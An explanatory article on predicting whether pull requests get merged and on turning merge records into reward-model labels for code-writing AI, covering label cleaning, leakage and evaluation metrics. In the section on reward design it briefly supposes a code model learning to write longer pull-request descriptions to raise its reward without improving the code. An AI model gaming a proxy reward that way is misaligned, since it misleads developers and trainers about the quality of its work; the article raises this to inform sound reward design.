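# Predicting whether code changes will be merged, and using the predictions as rewards for code generation

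## What a merge predictor does and what a reward model must do

Many software projects receive code changes through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge into its code or close without merging. Hosting sites such as GitHub record each proposal and its outcome. Since about 2009, researchers have used records like these to train merge predictors, which are models that estimate the probability that a project will merge a given change.

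The records of merge decisions now also interest people who train AI systems to write code. That training often relies on a reward model, a learned model whose scores are used to train another model or select among its outputs. A merge predictor already scores code, but whether its score can work as a reward depends on what the predictor has learned. It may have learned something about good code, or its predictions may mostly reflect who wrote the change, where they submitted it, and which changes people chose to submit at all.

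### From proposal to decision

A contributor works on a separate copy of the code, either a branch in the project's repository or a fork, which is a copy of the whole repository under the contributor's own account. The contributor edits the copy, saves the edits as commits and opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request page shows the description, the discussion, the commits, the diff (the lines added and removed) and the results of automated checks such as tests and builds. Reviewers comment and the contributor adds commits in reply until somebody merges or closes the pull request.

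Anyone with push access, the right to write to the repository, can merge a pull request, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*. A project can also let GitHub merge a change automatically once it meets the project's requirements. These may include approving reviews, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests, but GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* notes that owners and administrators can merge without any approval. People can also close a pull request without judging its code. GitHub's *Closing a pull request* suggests doing so when the changes are unnecessary or another branch solves the problem differently.

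Most pull requests are merged within a few days. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) examined 166,884 pull requests in 291 GitHub projects and found that the projects merged 84.73% of them. Four in five merges happened within 3.7 days. The median pull request changed 20 lines, and only 12% of pull requests received comments on specific lines of code.

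Integrators, also called maintainers, decide whether to merge a pull request, and they say that they look at the code. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, by Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, surveyed 749 of them in 2014. They named code quality and style most often as the deciding factor, then fit with the project's goals and technical design, then tests. As the most common reasons to reject, 85% picked poor technical quality, 55% failing tests and 48% breaches of the project's conventions. But technical reasons accounted for only a small minority of the 350 unmerged pull requests that Gousios and colleagues read for the 2014 study. Perhaps integrators remember the cases in which they had to judge the code, while most closures happen for more mundane reasons, such as redundancy.

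Coding agents, AI programs that do programming tasks largely on their own, have further weakened the link between merging and review. Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that the party that merges or closes an agent's pull request may be a maintainer, a bot or the developer who launched the agent. In a sample of 33,596 agent pull requests to public repositories with more than 100 stars, 57.7% of merges came within six minutes of submission. Merged changes that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

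### The merge predictor as a triage tool

Written out, a merge predictor estimates

P(merged | change, author, project, time)

The bar means "given". The change term covers the diff and its description. The author term covers information such as past contributions and standing in the project, and the project term covers its size, activity and usual practices. The time term specifies when the prediction is made and how long the project has to decide. In *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?*, Dey and Mockus (2020) estimated the probability of acceptance within one month, since only about 6.5% of accepted changes took longer. They fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to 483,988 pull requests to popular JavaScript packages, starting with 50 variables describing the author, the change and the repositories involved.

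Dey and Mockus also defined the quality of a pull request as its probability of being merged, an important choice for rewards. They argued that quality has no universal definition. The practical argument for using merge probability is that integrators know the context and take it into account when they decide. But the probability depends on the author as well as the change, so the same patch can differ in quality depending on whether a core developer or a stranger sends it.

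That is not a serious defect for triage, the sorting of incoming work by what deserves attention first, which is what these researchers wanted to help with. In *Automatically Prioritizing Pull Requests*, van der Veen, Gousios and Zaidman (2015) built a "priority inbox" that recommends which pull requests a project owner should look at next, ranked by the chance of new activity. Later tools ranked requests by their predicted outcome. *Using Machine Intelligence to Prioritise Code Review Requests* (2021) found that existing approaches often rank requests by whether, or how fast, the project will merge them.

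*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) describes the intended user of its prediction tool as Bob, a reviewer with too many changes to review in the time available. Without the tool, Bob reviews changes in order of arrival or at random, and spends some of that time on changes that their authors later abandon, which made up about 12% of the total in the three projects studied. With the tool, Bob starts with the changes most likely to be merged. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 59 open-source developers agreed that they needed such a prediction. If a trusted author's changes are nearly always merged, the tool can save Bob time by using that pattern, even if it can't assess the code itself.

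### The reward model

Tests are the usual source of reward for code-writing models, but much code has no tests. Tests also don't measure whether code is easy to maintain or fits the project, and maintainers would reject many patches that pass them. A learned score could fill part of that gap, but it does not replace running the code where that is possible. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends execution as the basis of the reward wherever it takes little time or compute, and warns against treating stand-ins such as similarity to a reference solution as evidence of correctness.

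Reward models learn from labels of two main kinds. One is the preference pair: two versions of code for the same task, one labelled better than the other. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the standard treatment, which goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. The model gives each version a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

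P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences probable, by minimising for each pair

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

If the better version scores 2 points higher, the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

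The other kind of label belongs to a single item, for instance y = 1 for a merged change and y = 0 for an unmerged one. The model turns its score s into a probability p = σ(s), and training minimises the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A neural merge predictor usually learns this way. Here the absolute level of the score matters, because the model has to get the merge probability right for each change separately.

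The simplest way to use the finished score is best-of-n selection, in which a code-writing model produces n candidates for a task and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that reads the whole record of an agent's attempt and estimates whether it solved the task. Using the reward model to pick one of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repository issues, from 51.6% to 62.0%. The training labels came from tests, so the result supports the method but doesn't show whether merge records would work as labels. Developers can also use the score to filter data for fine-tuning, keeping the high-scoring samples and training the code-writing model further to imitate them.

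Reinforcement learning uses the score more intensively. The model writes several candidates for a task, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of output that scored well. In group-relative methods, each candidate competes only with the others for the same task:

advantage of a candidate = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four patches score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. Shum and colleagues used a method of this family. Adding their model's score to the test result raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 51.8% with tests alone to 54.8%.

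### Base rate, AUC and calibration

Evaluations of predictors use three quantities. The base rate is the share of pull requests in a dataset that the projects merged. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random merged change above a random unmerged one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, projects merge about 80% of the changes to which it assigns a probability of 0.8.

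A high base rate can make a useless model look excellent. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained several predictors on data in which projects had merged 91.8% of the pull requests, using only what a maintainer could see at submission. Their random forest reached an F1 score of 0.958, while a rule that always predicts "merged" got 0.957. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that were right with the share of actual merges that the model caught. The forest's AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.500 for the rule. Calibration alone would not have revealed the problem either, because a model that gives every change a 0.918 probability of being merged is perfectly calibrated on this dataset but cannot distinguish between any two changes.

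When a reward model is used for reinforcement learning, its AUC and calibration can matter more than its success at best-of-n selection. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that improved best-of-n selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One had an AUC 0.095 higher and a third of the other's calibration error. Reinforcement learning went smoothly with that model but became unstable and collapsed with the other. Their plausible explanation is that best-of-n only needs the top-ranked candidate to be right, while reinforcement learning uses every score, including those of near misses. But the experiment compared only one pair of models, which differed in both AUC and calibration, so it doesn't show which difference caused the collapse.

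### Different changes in a queue, rival patches for one task

A queue holds changes by different people for different purposes, and the datasets behind most predictors pool many projects on top of that. A reward has to order several candidate patches for one task in one repository. To see how much this changes, suppose that the log-odds of a merge, log(p / (1 − p)), were a plain sum:

log-odds = code quality + author's standing + project's openness + timing

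In triage, all four terms vary between pull requests, so a predictor that estimates any of them well will order the queue better. Rival patches for one task share the same last three terms. These cancel in the Bradley–Terry difference, leaving only the first term. If the reward is the log-odds, they also cancel when a group-relative method subtracts the group's mean. Real predictors are less neatly additive, but the sum shows how most of a model's accuracy can come from information that is useless as a reward.

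If one project merges 90 of its 100 pull requests and another merges 50 of 100, a predictor that ignores the code and reports each project's merge rate is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.74. But it gives any two patches for the same bug the same score. A real predictor of this type would give them nearly equal scores, which may be worse. When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, scores of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 produce exactly the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, so small accidental differences can affect the code-writing model's training as much as large real ones.

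A reward also changes what gets written. A triage tool works on pull requests that already exist, so it can use any past pattern that still holds. Pansuriya and colleagues found that description length and title length ranked above most measures of the change's size in their random forest. They caution that these signals predict the decision but don't cause it. Bob can still use them, because authors who explain their changes at length may well have taken care over the code. But a model rewarded for the same signals can write longer descriptions without improving the code.

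## Turning merge records into training labels

Before a model can learn from a merge record, somebody has to turn the record into a label. GitHub stores two times for each pull request: when it closed and when somebody merged it. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* sets out the usual rule, which fits on three lines:

y = 1 if the request has a merge time

y = 0 if the request has closed and has no merge time

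no label if the request is still open

*Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) applies the same rule to Gerrit, a review system in which each change has the status Merged, Abandoned or New. The rule is easy to apply and labels nearly every old record. But y = 1 only means that an account with write access merged the change, and y = 0 only means that a person or a bot closed it. Training a reward model requires labels that reflect a judgement of the code, so most of the labelling work is finding the records where somebody judged it.

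### Open and draft requests

Open pull requests have no outcome yet, so researchers usually leave them out. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan, 2021) also left out requests that the same person submitted and merged, because it studied how people judge others' work. These two rules removed 1,521,599 of its 4,029,190 pull requests (38%), leaving 2,039,601 merged and 467,990 unmerged.

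Draft pull requests, which their authors have marked on GitHub as not ready, are harder to label. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined nf-core, a community that maintains pipelines for scientific data analysis. With other factors held constant, the odds that a request closed without a merge were 13.81 times as high for drafts. A closed draft usually means that its author gave up on the change or never meant the project to merge it. A model trained on closed drafts as negatives would learn to recognise unfinished work, which has some value, but it would learn little about what maintainers reject. It makes sense to drop requests that were still drafts when they closed and keep those that their authors later marked as ready.

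### The time window

The date of collection also affects the labels. Suppose a project merges good changes within two days and takes two months to close bad ones. A dataset collected today would include last month's merges but not last month's rejections, so recent code would look better than older code. The remedy is to set a minimum age and drop every request younger than that at collection, even if it already has an outcome.

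Dey and Mockus set the cutoff for merging at one month. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted merges within seven days and collected the data when the newest pull request was four weeks old. A week was long enough for the study's population, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In the first phase, 92.7% of the main group's pull requests merged within seven days and 73.9% within one hour.

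A short window turns late merges into negatives. That is fine for predicting merge speed, but a five-week review doesn't make the code worse. A long window has a different problem, because projects close old requests. *Extending the team with a project-specific bot* (2021) describes a bot for the proof assistant Coq. If a request has had an unresolved merge conflict for more than 30 days, the bot posts a warning, waits another 30 days and closes the request. Such a request would still be open after one month but closed after three, so a three-month window would label it a rejection even though nobody had judged the code in the meantime. A long window therefore works best with a check on why each request closed.

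### Which version carries the label

A pull request can change many times between opening and merging, but the decision to merge applies only to the last version. For triage, labeling the first version with the outcome is reasonable, because reviewers see that version when deciding where to look. Using the same label as a reward would give the first version credit for later repairs. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests by coding agents. In 7.7% of them, the agent had revised its code after a reviewer's feedback. In another 7.7%, a reviewer had added commits before the merge, so even the final version was partly a person's work.

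*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark for predicting merges in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the proof language Lean. It labels snapshots of the code at particular commits, using only those that passed the project's build checks. The version that Mathlib accepted counts as merge-ready. The first version that passed the checks counts as not merge-ready if its author later revised it. The last version of a pull request that Mathlib never merged also counts as not merge-ready, if it passed the checks.

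This produced 11,409 positive and 4,486 negative snapshots. Only 799 of the negatives came from requests that Mathlib never merged. The other 3,687 were early versions of changes that it eventually accepted, so "not merge-ready" mostly means "revised later". This label is more suitable for a reward than the fate of the whole request, because the early and accepted versions share an author, a project and a purpose. But authors also revise code that wasn't at fault, for example to add a lemma they had forgotten, and the label still counts the earlier version as faulty.

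Earlier versions of a request can be hard to find because many projects "squash" it, combining its commits into one when they merge it, or "rebase" it, replaying the commits on top of the latest code. Both can hide the original commits. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) collected 65,006 merged requests from the Apache Software Foundation's Java projects. Of these, 16,668 had been squashed or rebased, and their histories had to be reconstructed from GitHub's log of events. Skipping this step loses about a quarter of the review histories in projects like these, and the share lost varies by project because merging habits differ.

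### Merges that look like closures

Maintainers can also accept a change without using GitHub's merge button, by copying the commits across by hand or with a bot and then closing the request. GitHub then shows a closed request with no merge time, so the usual rule labels the accepted code as rejected. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) repeats an earlier warning that most merges happened this way, and uses two of four published heuristics to find them. Nadri and colleagues knew of the problem but counted requests as unmerged if their commits had been cherry-picked (copied across individually).

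The problem may now be smaller in many projects. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) searched for hidden merges among 707 unmerged requests that its labellers had marked as not fixing the linked issue. It found 20 (just under 3%) whose changes might have reached the main code anyway. The overall share could be higher, because the sample left out unmerged requests that the labellers already knew had landed.

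The usual rule fails almost completely in some projects. Mathlib merges through Bors, a bot that tests approved changes, adds them to the main code and closes the request, adding "[Merged by Bors]" to the start of its title. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a Mathlib request as merged if it has a merge time, the Bors prefix or the label "ready-to-merge". By this rule, Mathlib had merged 32,787 of 37,249 closed requests.

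The title prefix used to correct the label also reveals the answer to any model that reads it. Spangher and colleagues predicted merging from the raw titles alone with an AUC of 0.978, which fell to 0.794 when the prefix was removed. The prefix should therefore be deleted from the model's input, but only after it has been used to correct the label.

### An audit of 141,000 pull requests

Spangher and colleagues also built a general GitHub corpus of about 141,000 pull requests, as part of a larger dataset of human judgements, and checked it for faults of this kind. Projects had merged about 86% of the requests and rejected 19,605, but merge rates varied widely between repositories. Repositories that merge at least 85% of requests supplied 71% of the corpus, and those that merge less than 30% supplied 14%. Only about 15% came from repositories with a more balanced merge rate, between 30% and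 70%.

With such a split, the repository's name nearly determines the label. In one version of the data, a predictor that used only each repository's merge rate reached an AUC of 0.794. Such a predictor can't rank competing patches for the same bug.

The audit also found that about 1.6% of requests had a marker in the title such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[draft]" or "do not merge". Projects merged only 7% of those marked "do not merge". Another 66 requests were listed in the corpus as rejected, although their titles showed that the Bors bot had merged them. These are only 0.3% of the rejections, but they all come from the few projects that use the bot, where they could make up a large share of the negatives.

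Spangher and colleagues changed the 66 labels to "merged", did the same for requests that similar bots had merged, and removed requests written by bots. They deleted the title markers but kept the requests that had them. This stops a model from reading the answer in the title, but the requests remain as negative examples, with no sign that they went unmerged because their authors had said not to merge them. For Mathlib they dropped such requests, which seems the better choice for a reward.

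To deal with the split between repositories, they balanced the classes within each one. They kept only repositories with at least ten merged and ten unmerged pull requests, then randomly discarded examples from the larger class until the two were equal. They also dropped any repository whose merged and rejected requests had median creation dates more than 12 months apart, since a model could otherwise learn to tell old code from new. This left 7,776 pull requests from 239 repositories.

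Balancing changes what the predicted probability means. If a dataset keeps all the unmerged requests of a repository but only a fraction f of the merged ones, the odds of a merge in the data shrink by the factor f. To recover the real odds, one has to undo this:

real log-odds = model's log-odds − log f

In a repository with 90 merged and 10 unmerged requests, balancing keeps 10 of the 90 merged requests, so f is 1/9 and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real merge probability of 0.9. The correction is the same for every patch in the repository, so it matters only when the score is read as a probability.

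### When authors merge their own work

None of these repairs ensures that a merge involved a second person. Hua examined 2,019 merged pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Developers merged their own requests in 95% of cases, and 90% of the requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour in every phase of the study.

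Selecting contributors from outside the project does not ensure independent review. Hua found that authors with no public relationship to the repository had merged their own work in 94% of their merged requests, compared with 97% for owners, members and collaborators. GitHub's public data hides private memberships and some permissions, so many apparent outsiders can merge. A filter for independent review therefore has to compare the author's account with the account that merged the request, and look for an approval by somebody else.

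Hua also tested whether better models lead to more merges. In June 2026 a US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five upgrades to newer models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

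Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do. The label may also be too coarse to show improvement. In the week before an upgrade, 83.8% of the developers who later switched had all their requests merged, so their merge rate could not rise. Either way, a reward model trained on these merges would have few examples in which better code led to a different label.

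A self-merge still shows, according to Hua, that the developer considered the work done. With a coding agent, the person who merges is often not the one who wrote the code, so the merge can mean that somebody who knew what they had asked for accepted the result. Developers reverted only 17 of the 5,878 merged requests in the main group within 30 days, although Hua couldn't see repairs made in other ways. But a self-merge is not evidence that anybody read the code or compared it with the project's standards.

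These figures describe the users of one tool. Hua found the requests through a line in the description that names the Claude model, which only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests have. By design, about half of the 2,019 requests came from apparent outsiders, so the sample doesn't show how common self-merging is on GitHub as a whole.

Even an independent merge doesn't establish that the code solved the task. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* examined 536 reported issues, each linked to at least one merged request. For 60 of them, none of the linked merged requests contained the fix. Some only made preparatory changes. A reward meant to measure whether a patch solves the task needs a test result as well as the merge label.

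### What a closure means

Negatives are scarcer than positives and harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues read the review histories of 30 randomly sampled requests that Mathlib had never merged, and found a documented technical concern in 20. In 16 of these the concern applied to the snapshot in the benchmark, and in 15 the evidence given to the models supported it. So half of the sampled negatives were demonstrably negative for a reason that a model could have seen, though with only 30 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Xie and colleagues add that the remaining requests weren't necessarily ready to merge, because their histories don't show what was wrong with them, if anything was.

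Mathlib's reviewers are careful, and these snapshots had all passed its build checks. Results for coding agents in other projects are no more encouraging. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 500 stars, excluding those with no human comments. They attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to workflow causes, such as duplicates and inactivity, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found no clear reason for 151 of 306 unmerged agent fixes. Another 53 had closed through inactivity, and only 17 because the fix was wrong or incomplete. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), failed tests accounted for 18.1% of closures, and maintainers had rejected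 the fix after review and revision in 4.9%.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of unmerged requests that closed because of their code, and suppose that the others are as good as the merged ones. A predictor of code quality can then only guess on those others, so

measured AUC = q × true AUC + (1 − q) × 0.5

A perfect judge of code would get an AUC of 0.75 if q were one half, and 0.68 if q were Peralta and colleagues' 35.7%. The abandoned requests are probably somewhat worse on average than supposed, so the real ceiling should be higher. Still, a modest AUC on raw merge labels could be due to poor labels as much as to a poor model.

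Whether a request is closed through neglect, without a judgement, depends on who sent it and how busy the project was. A model can therefore learn to predict neglect instead of reviewers' judgements. If these closures happened at random, they would only dilute the training signal.

Spangher and colleagues dealt with this in a subset of the Mathlib data by dropping unmerged requests that had received no review, which made up 504 of the 985 rejections. Many of these had merge conflicts, waited on another request or were unfinished. They kept merges without review comments, arguing that these are real positives. That is reasonable for Mathlib, where a maintainer has to approve the change, but it would be a mistake in data like Hua's, where the person who wrote the change has usually merged it themselves if there are no review comments.

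### Filtering 1,000 records

The example below applies these rules to 1,000 invented pull requests from a mixture of projects. The proportions are in line with the studies above.

| Rule | Merged | Closed unmerged | Open | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 780 | 160 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Drop requests opened in the last 90 days | 720 | 150 | 30 | 900 |
| Drop requests that are still open | 720 | 150 | 0 | 870 |
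| Relabel 10 closures whose code the project took | 730 | 140 | 0 | 870 |
| Drop drafts and requests by bots | 670 | 120 | 0 | 790 |
| Drop self-merges without another account's approval | 270 | 120 | 0 | 390 |
| Drop closures without a documented technical concern | 270 | 45 | 0 | 315 |
| Drop requests whose final version is lost | 250 | 40 | 0 | 290 |
| Balance within repositories, at least 10 of each class | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

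In the last step, two repositories have enough closures to qualify, one with 18 and the other with 12. The remaining 10 closures are spread across projects with too few to qualify.

Filtering removes most of the doubtful labels but changes the merge rate little. Projects merged 83% of the decided requests in the raw data and 86% of the 290 that remain before balancing. Balancing is the easiest rule to relax, because training can give the rarer class more weight instead of discarding merged requests. But if a repository has no usable closures, the model can't learn from its data how accepted code differs from rejected code there, however many merges the data includes. The full set of rules keeps 6% of the records, so a training set of 10,000 labels would require about 170,000 pull requests before filtering.

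## Predicting merges from counts, histories and other features

The simplest merge predictors take a table as input. Each row is a proposed change, and each column is a feature, a number or category such as lines added, description length or the author's past merge rate. One more column records whether the change was merged. Over the years, researchers moved from features of the code to features of the people involved, and accuracy rose as they did.

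### From keyword counts to author histories

Jeong and colleagues (2009) predicted whether Mozilla's Firefox and Core projects would accept a patch submitted through Bugzilla, a bug tracker. Their features included counts of programming keywords such as "boolean", "break" and "catch", the number of brackets in the patch, and details of the bug report, but no record of the author's earlier work. They used a Bayesian network, a model that links features and outcome through conditional probabilities. According to Islam and colleagues, they suggested that projects could accept some patches automatically and that authors could check a patch before submitting it.

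Gousios and colleagues added that record in 2014. In their study of GitHub pull requests, they also trained classifiers on 15 features of the request, the project and the developer. The developer features included the number of earlier requests the author had made and the share of them that the project had merged. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.94, against 0.75 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. But they calculated the features when each request closed, to capture the effect of the discussion. The features therefore included the number of comments, the number of participants, and whether the word "conflict" appeared in the comments. This makes sense for explaining decisions, but that information isn't available when a request arrives.

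In *Early prediction of merged code changes to prioritize reviewing tasks*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) tried to predict whether a change would be merged as soon as it was submitted. They collected 166,215 changes from the Gerrit systems of Eclipse, LibreOffice and OpenStack, used only the first version of each patch, and computed 34 features. They sorted each project's changes by date, divided them into 11 equal windows, and tested on each window after the first with a model trained on all earlier windows. Their random forest averaged an AUC of 0.73.

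Fan and colleagues also rebuilt the two earlier methods on the same data. Jeong's features gave AUCs between 0.53 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Fan and colleagues had no bug reports and could use the full list of Java keywords only for Eclipse. The features from the 2014 GitHub study gave 0.64 to 0.68, well below 0.94. The projects and the order of training and testing had changed, and two features were unavailable from Gerrit, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one change.

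The most informative features in Fan and colleagues' model all described the author of the change: the share of their earlier changes that were merged, the number of their earlier changes, the number in the same part of the project, and how closely their collaborators worked with one another. The model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.68 when given only the author's experience, and 0.53 to 0.57 when given only code features, such as the number of lines, files and directories changed.

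### How trees turn a table into a probability

Most of these predictors consist of decision trees. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature, such as whether the author's merge rate exceeds 0.6 and then whether the patch adds more than 200 lines. At each step, the training algorithm selects the test that best separates merged from unmerged changes. Each sequence of tests ends in a leaf, and the tree predicts the outcome that was more common among the training changes in that leaf.

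A single deep tree tends to fit accidents in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the rows, with a random handful of features to choose from at each test. The trees then make different mistakes, which partly cancel. The probability is the share of trees that vote for a merge:

p(x) = (number of trees voting "merged" for x) / (number of trees)

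Dey and Mockus used a random forest of 500 trees, choosing each split from six randomly selected features. If 410 of the trees predict "merged", the forest's estimated probability of a merge is 0.82.

Boosted trees work in sequence. The model starts from the log-odds of the base rate, s₀, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain:

s(x) = s₀ + η [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)]

p(x) = σ(s(x))

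Here f₁ to f_T are the outputs of the trees, and the learning rate η keeps each correction small. Suppose the base rate is 0.8, so s₀ is 1.39, and the first tree puts ten changes in one leaf, five of which were merged. The base rate predicts eight merges, so the errors y − p add up to −3. The usual formula divides this by the sum of p(1 − p), here 1.6, which gives the leaf a value of −1.875. With η at 0.1, the log-odds for these changes fall to 1.20 and the probability to 0.77. Later trees move the probability further towards the observed 0.5.

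Merged changes far outnumber abandoned ones, so Fan and colleagues weighted errors on abandoned changes more heavily in training, in proportion to their rarity. This shifts the predicted probabilities just as balancing the dataset does, and the same kind of correction reverses the shift.

### PredCR and the reviewer list

Islam and colleagues' triage tool, PredCR, uses boosted trees from the LightGBM library. They trained and tested it on 146,612 changes from LibreOffice, Eclipse and GerritHub, using 25 features and the same 11-window test. Its AUC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.71 for their version of Fan and colleagues' model on the same data.

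Most of the gain came from the features. Logistic regression with PredCR's 25 features averaged 0.79, a random forest 0.84 and a small neural network about the same. The new family of features described the reviewers: how many people and bots were on a change's reviewer list, how long the people had been registered, and how many changes they had recently handled. Islam and colleagues tested each family by using it alone and by removing it from the full model. The table shows their results, averaged over the three projects.

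| Family | Examples | AUC with this family alone | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | number on the list, experience, recent reviews | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Author | merge rate, earlier changes, recent activity | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Project | merge rate, changes per week | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Code | lines, files and directories changed | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Text | description length, words such as "fix" | 0.53 | 0.85 |

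Removing all the code features lowered the AUC by between 0.001 and 0.007, depending on the project. A predictor can therefore seem strong while using almost no information from the change itself. The author's record may predict merges so well because it reflects skill, trust or favouritism.

A long reviewer list in a finished record may be a result of the review, because people can join after it begins. Fan and colleagues left out open changes partly because their reviewers might still change. Islam and colleagues state that they calculated all features at the first submission, so anyone who copies the method has to rebuild the reviewer list as it stood then.

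How well PredCR worked on a new project also depended on which project Islam and colleagues had trained it on. A model trained on LibreOffice had an AUC of only 0.64 on Eclipse and 0.67 on GerritHub, while one trained on GerritHub had an AUC of 0.81 on Eclipse. These tests ignored chronological order, so their AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.85.

Feature lists have kept growing. Zhang, Rastogi and Yu, in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, published a dataset with 96 features for 3,347,937 pull requests from 11,230 projects. With so many features, it is harder to check that each one would have been available when the prediction was needed.

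### Leakage from events after submission

Leakage is the use of information that would not exist when the prediction is needed, or that gives the answer away. Dey and Mockus's study of JavaScript packages shows unusually well how much leakage can affect results, because it reports them with and without the leaking features.

The 4,218 packages came from NPM, the main registry of JavaScript code, and each had more than 10,000 downloads a month. Projects had merged 60% of the requests. Dey and Mockus kept the 14 of their 50 candidate features that gave the best cross-validated results. These covered the size of the change, the merge rates of the author and the repository, the author's activity across public Git projects, the number of comments, and the request's age. They trained on a random 70% of the requests and tested on the other 30%.

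| Test | All 14 features | Without age and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of requests, all packages | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Later requests to one package, Bootstrap | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The second column leaves out the age feature and the counts of two kinds of comment. For the second row, Dey and Mockus trained on pre-2017 requests to Bootstrap, a popular web-design package, and tested on requests from 2017 onwards.

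Age was the most important feature in the full model. Dey and Mockus defined it as the time from a request's opening to its closing, capped at 30 days, while the label recorded whether the project merged the request within 30 days. A request at the cap cannot have a positive label, so its age reveals the label. About one request in twenty was at or near the cap. Age still helps a great deal with the rest, because projects merge requests faster than they reject them. About three quarters of accepted requests were merged within three days.

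None of this helps predict whether an open request will be merged. In the training table, an age of five days means somebody closed the request on the fifth day. A request that has been open for five days may stay open for another fifty, so its final age is still unknown. Comment counts have a similar problem. Requests with few or no comments were usually merged, those with a few more usually were not, and long discussions raised the chances again. A model can learn this pattern from finished discussions, but it can't apply it before the discussion has happened.

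Removing the three leaky features raised the share of Bootstrap's merged–unmerged pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order from 6% to 23%. The features also hid how much worse the model did on Bootstrap's later requests than on the random test. AUC was 0.01 lower on the later requests with the features and 0.12 lower without them. Part of the 0.12 drop may come from the passage of time and part from testing on a single project, where differences between projects no longer help. The AUC without the leaky features, 0.77, is the more relevant figure for a reward.

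Even 0.77 may be a little high, because Dey and Mockus treated the numbers of commits, lines and files as fixed at submission, but contributors often add commits during review. Gousios and colleagues left the number of commits out of their model of merge times because they could not measure it at submission.

Features that describe the past can also leak the outcome. Dey and Mockus dropped the author's formal association with the project, one of the strongest of the 50 candidate features, because GitHub may update it retroactively. In their data an author's association never changed, so anyone listed as a contributor seemed to have been one since their first request. If a newcomer earns that status through a merge, the status shown on their first request reveals its outcome. Dey and Mockus replaced the field with two others that recorded whether the author had submitted to the project before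 and whether the project had accepted any of those submissions. Neither mattered much, and they suspect that leakage explains part of the original field's importance in earlier studies.

Islam and colleagues found a subtler case in Fan and colleagues' published code. The code computed an author's past merge rate from all changes the author had created before the current one, including some still under review at the time. If an author submits two related patches on Monday and the project merges the first on Thursday, the second patch's "past" merge rate includes Thursday's decision. Islam and colleagues corrected this by counting only changes that had already closed.

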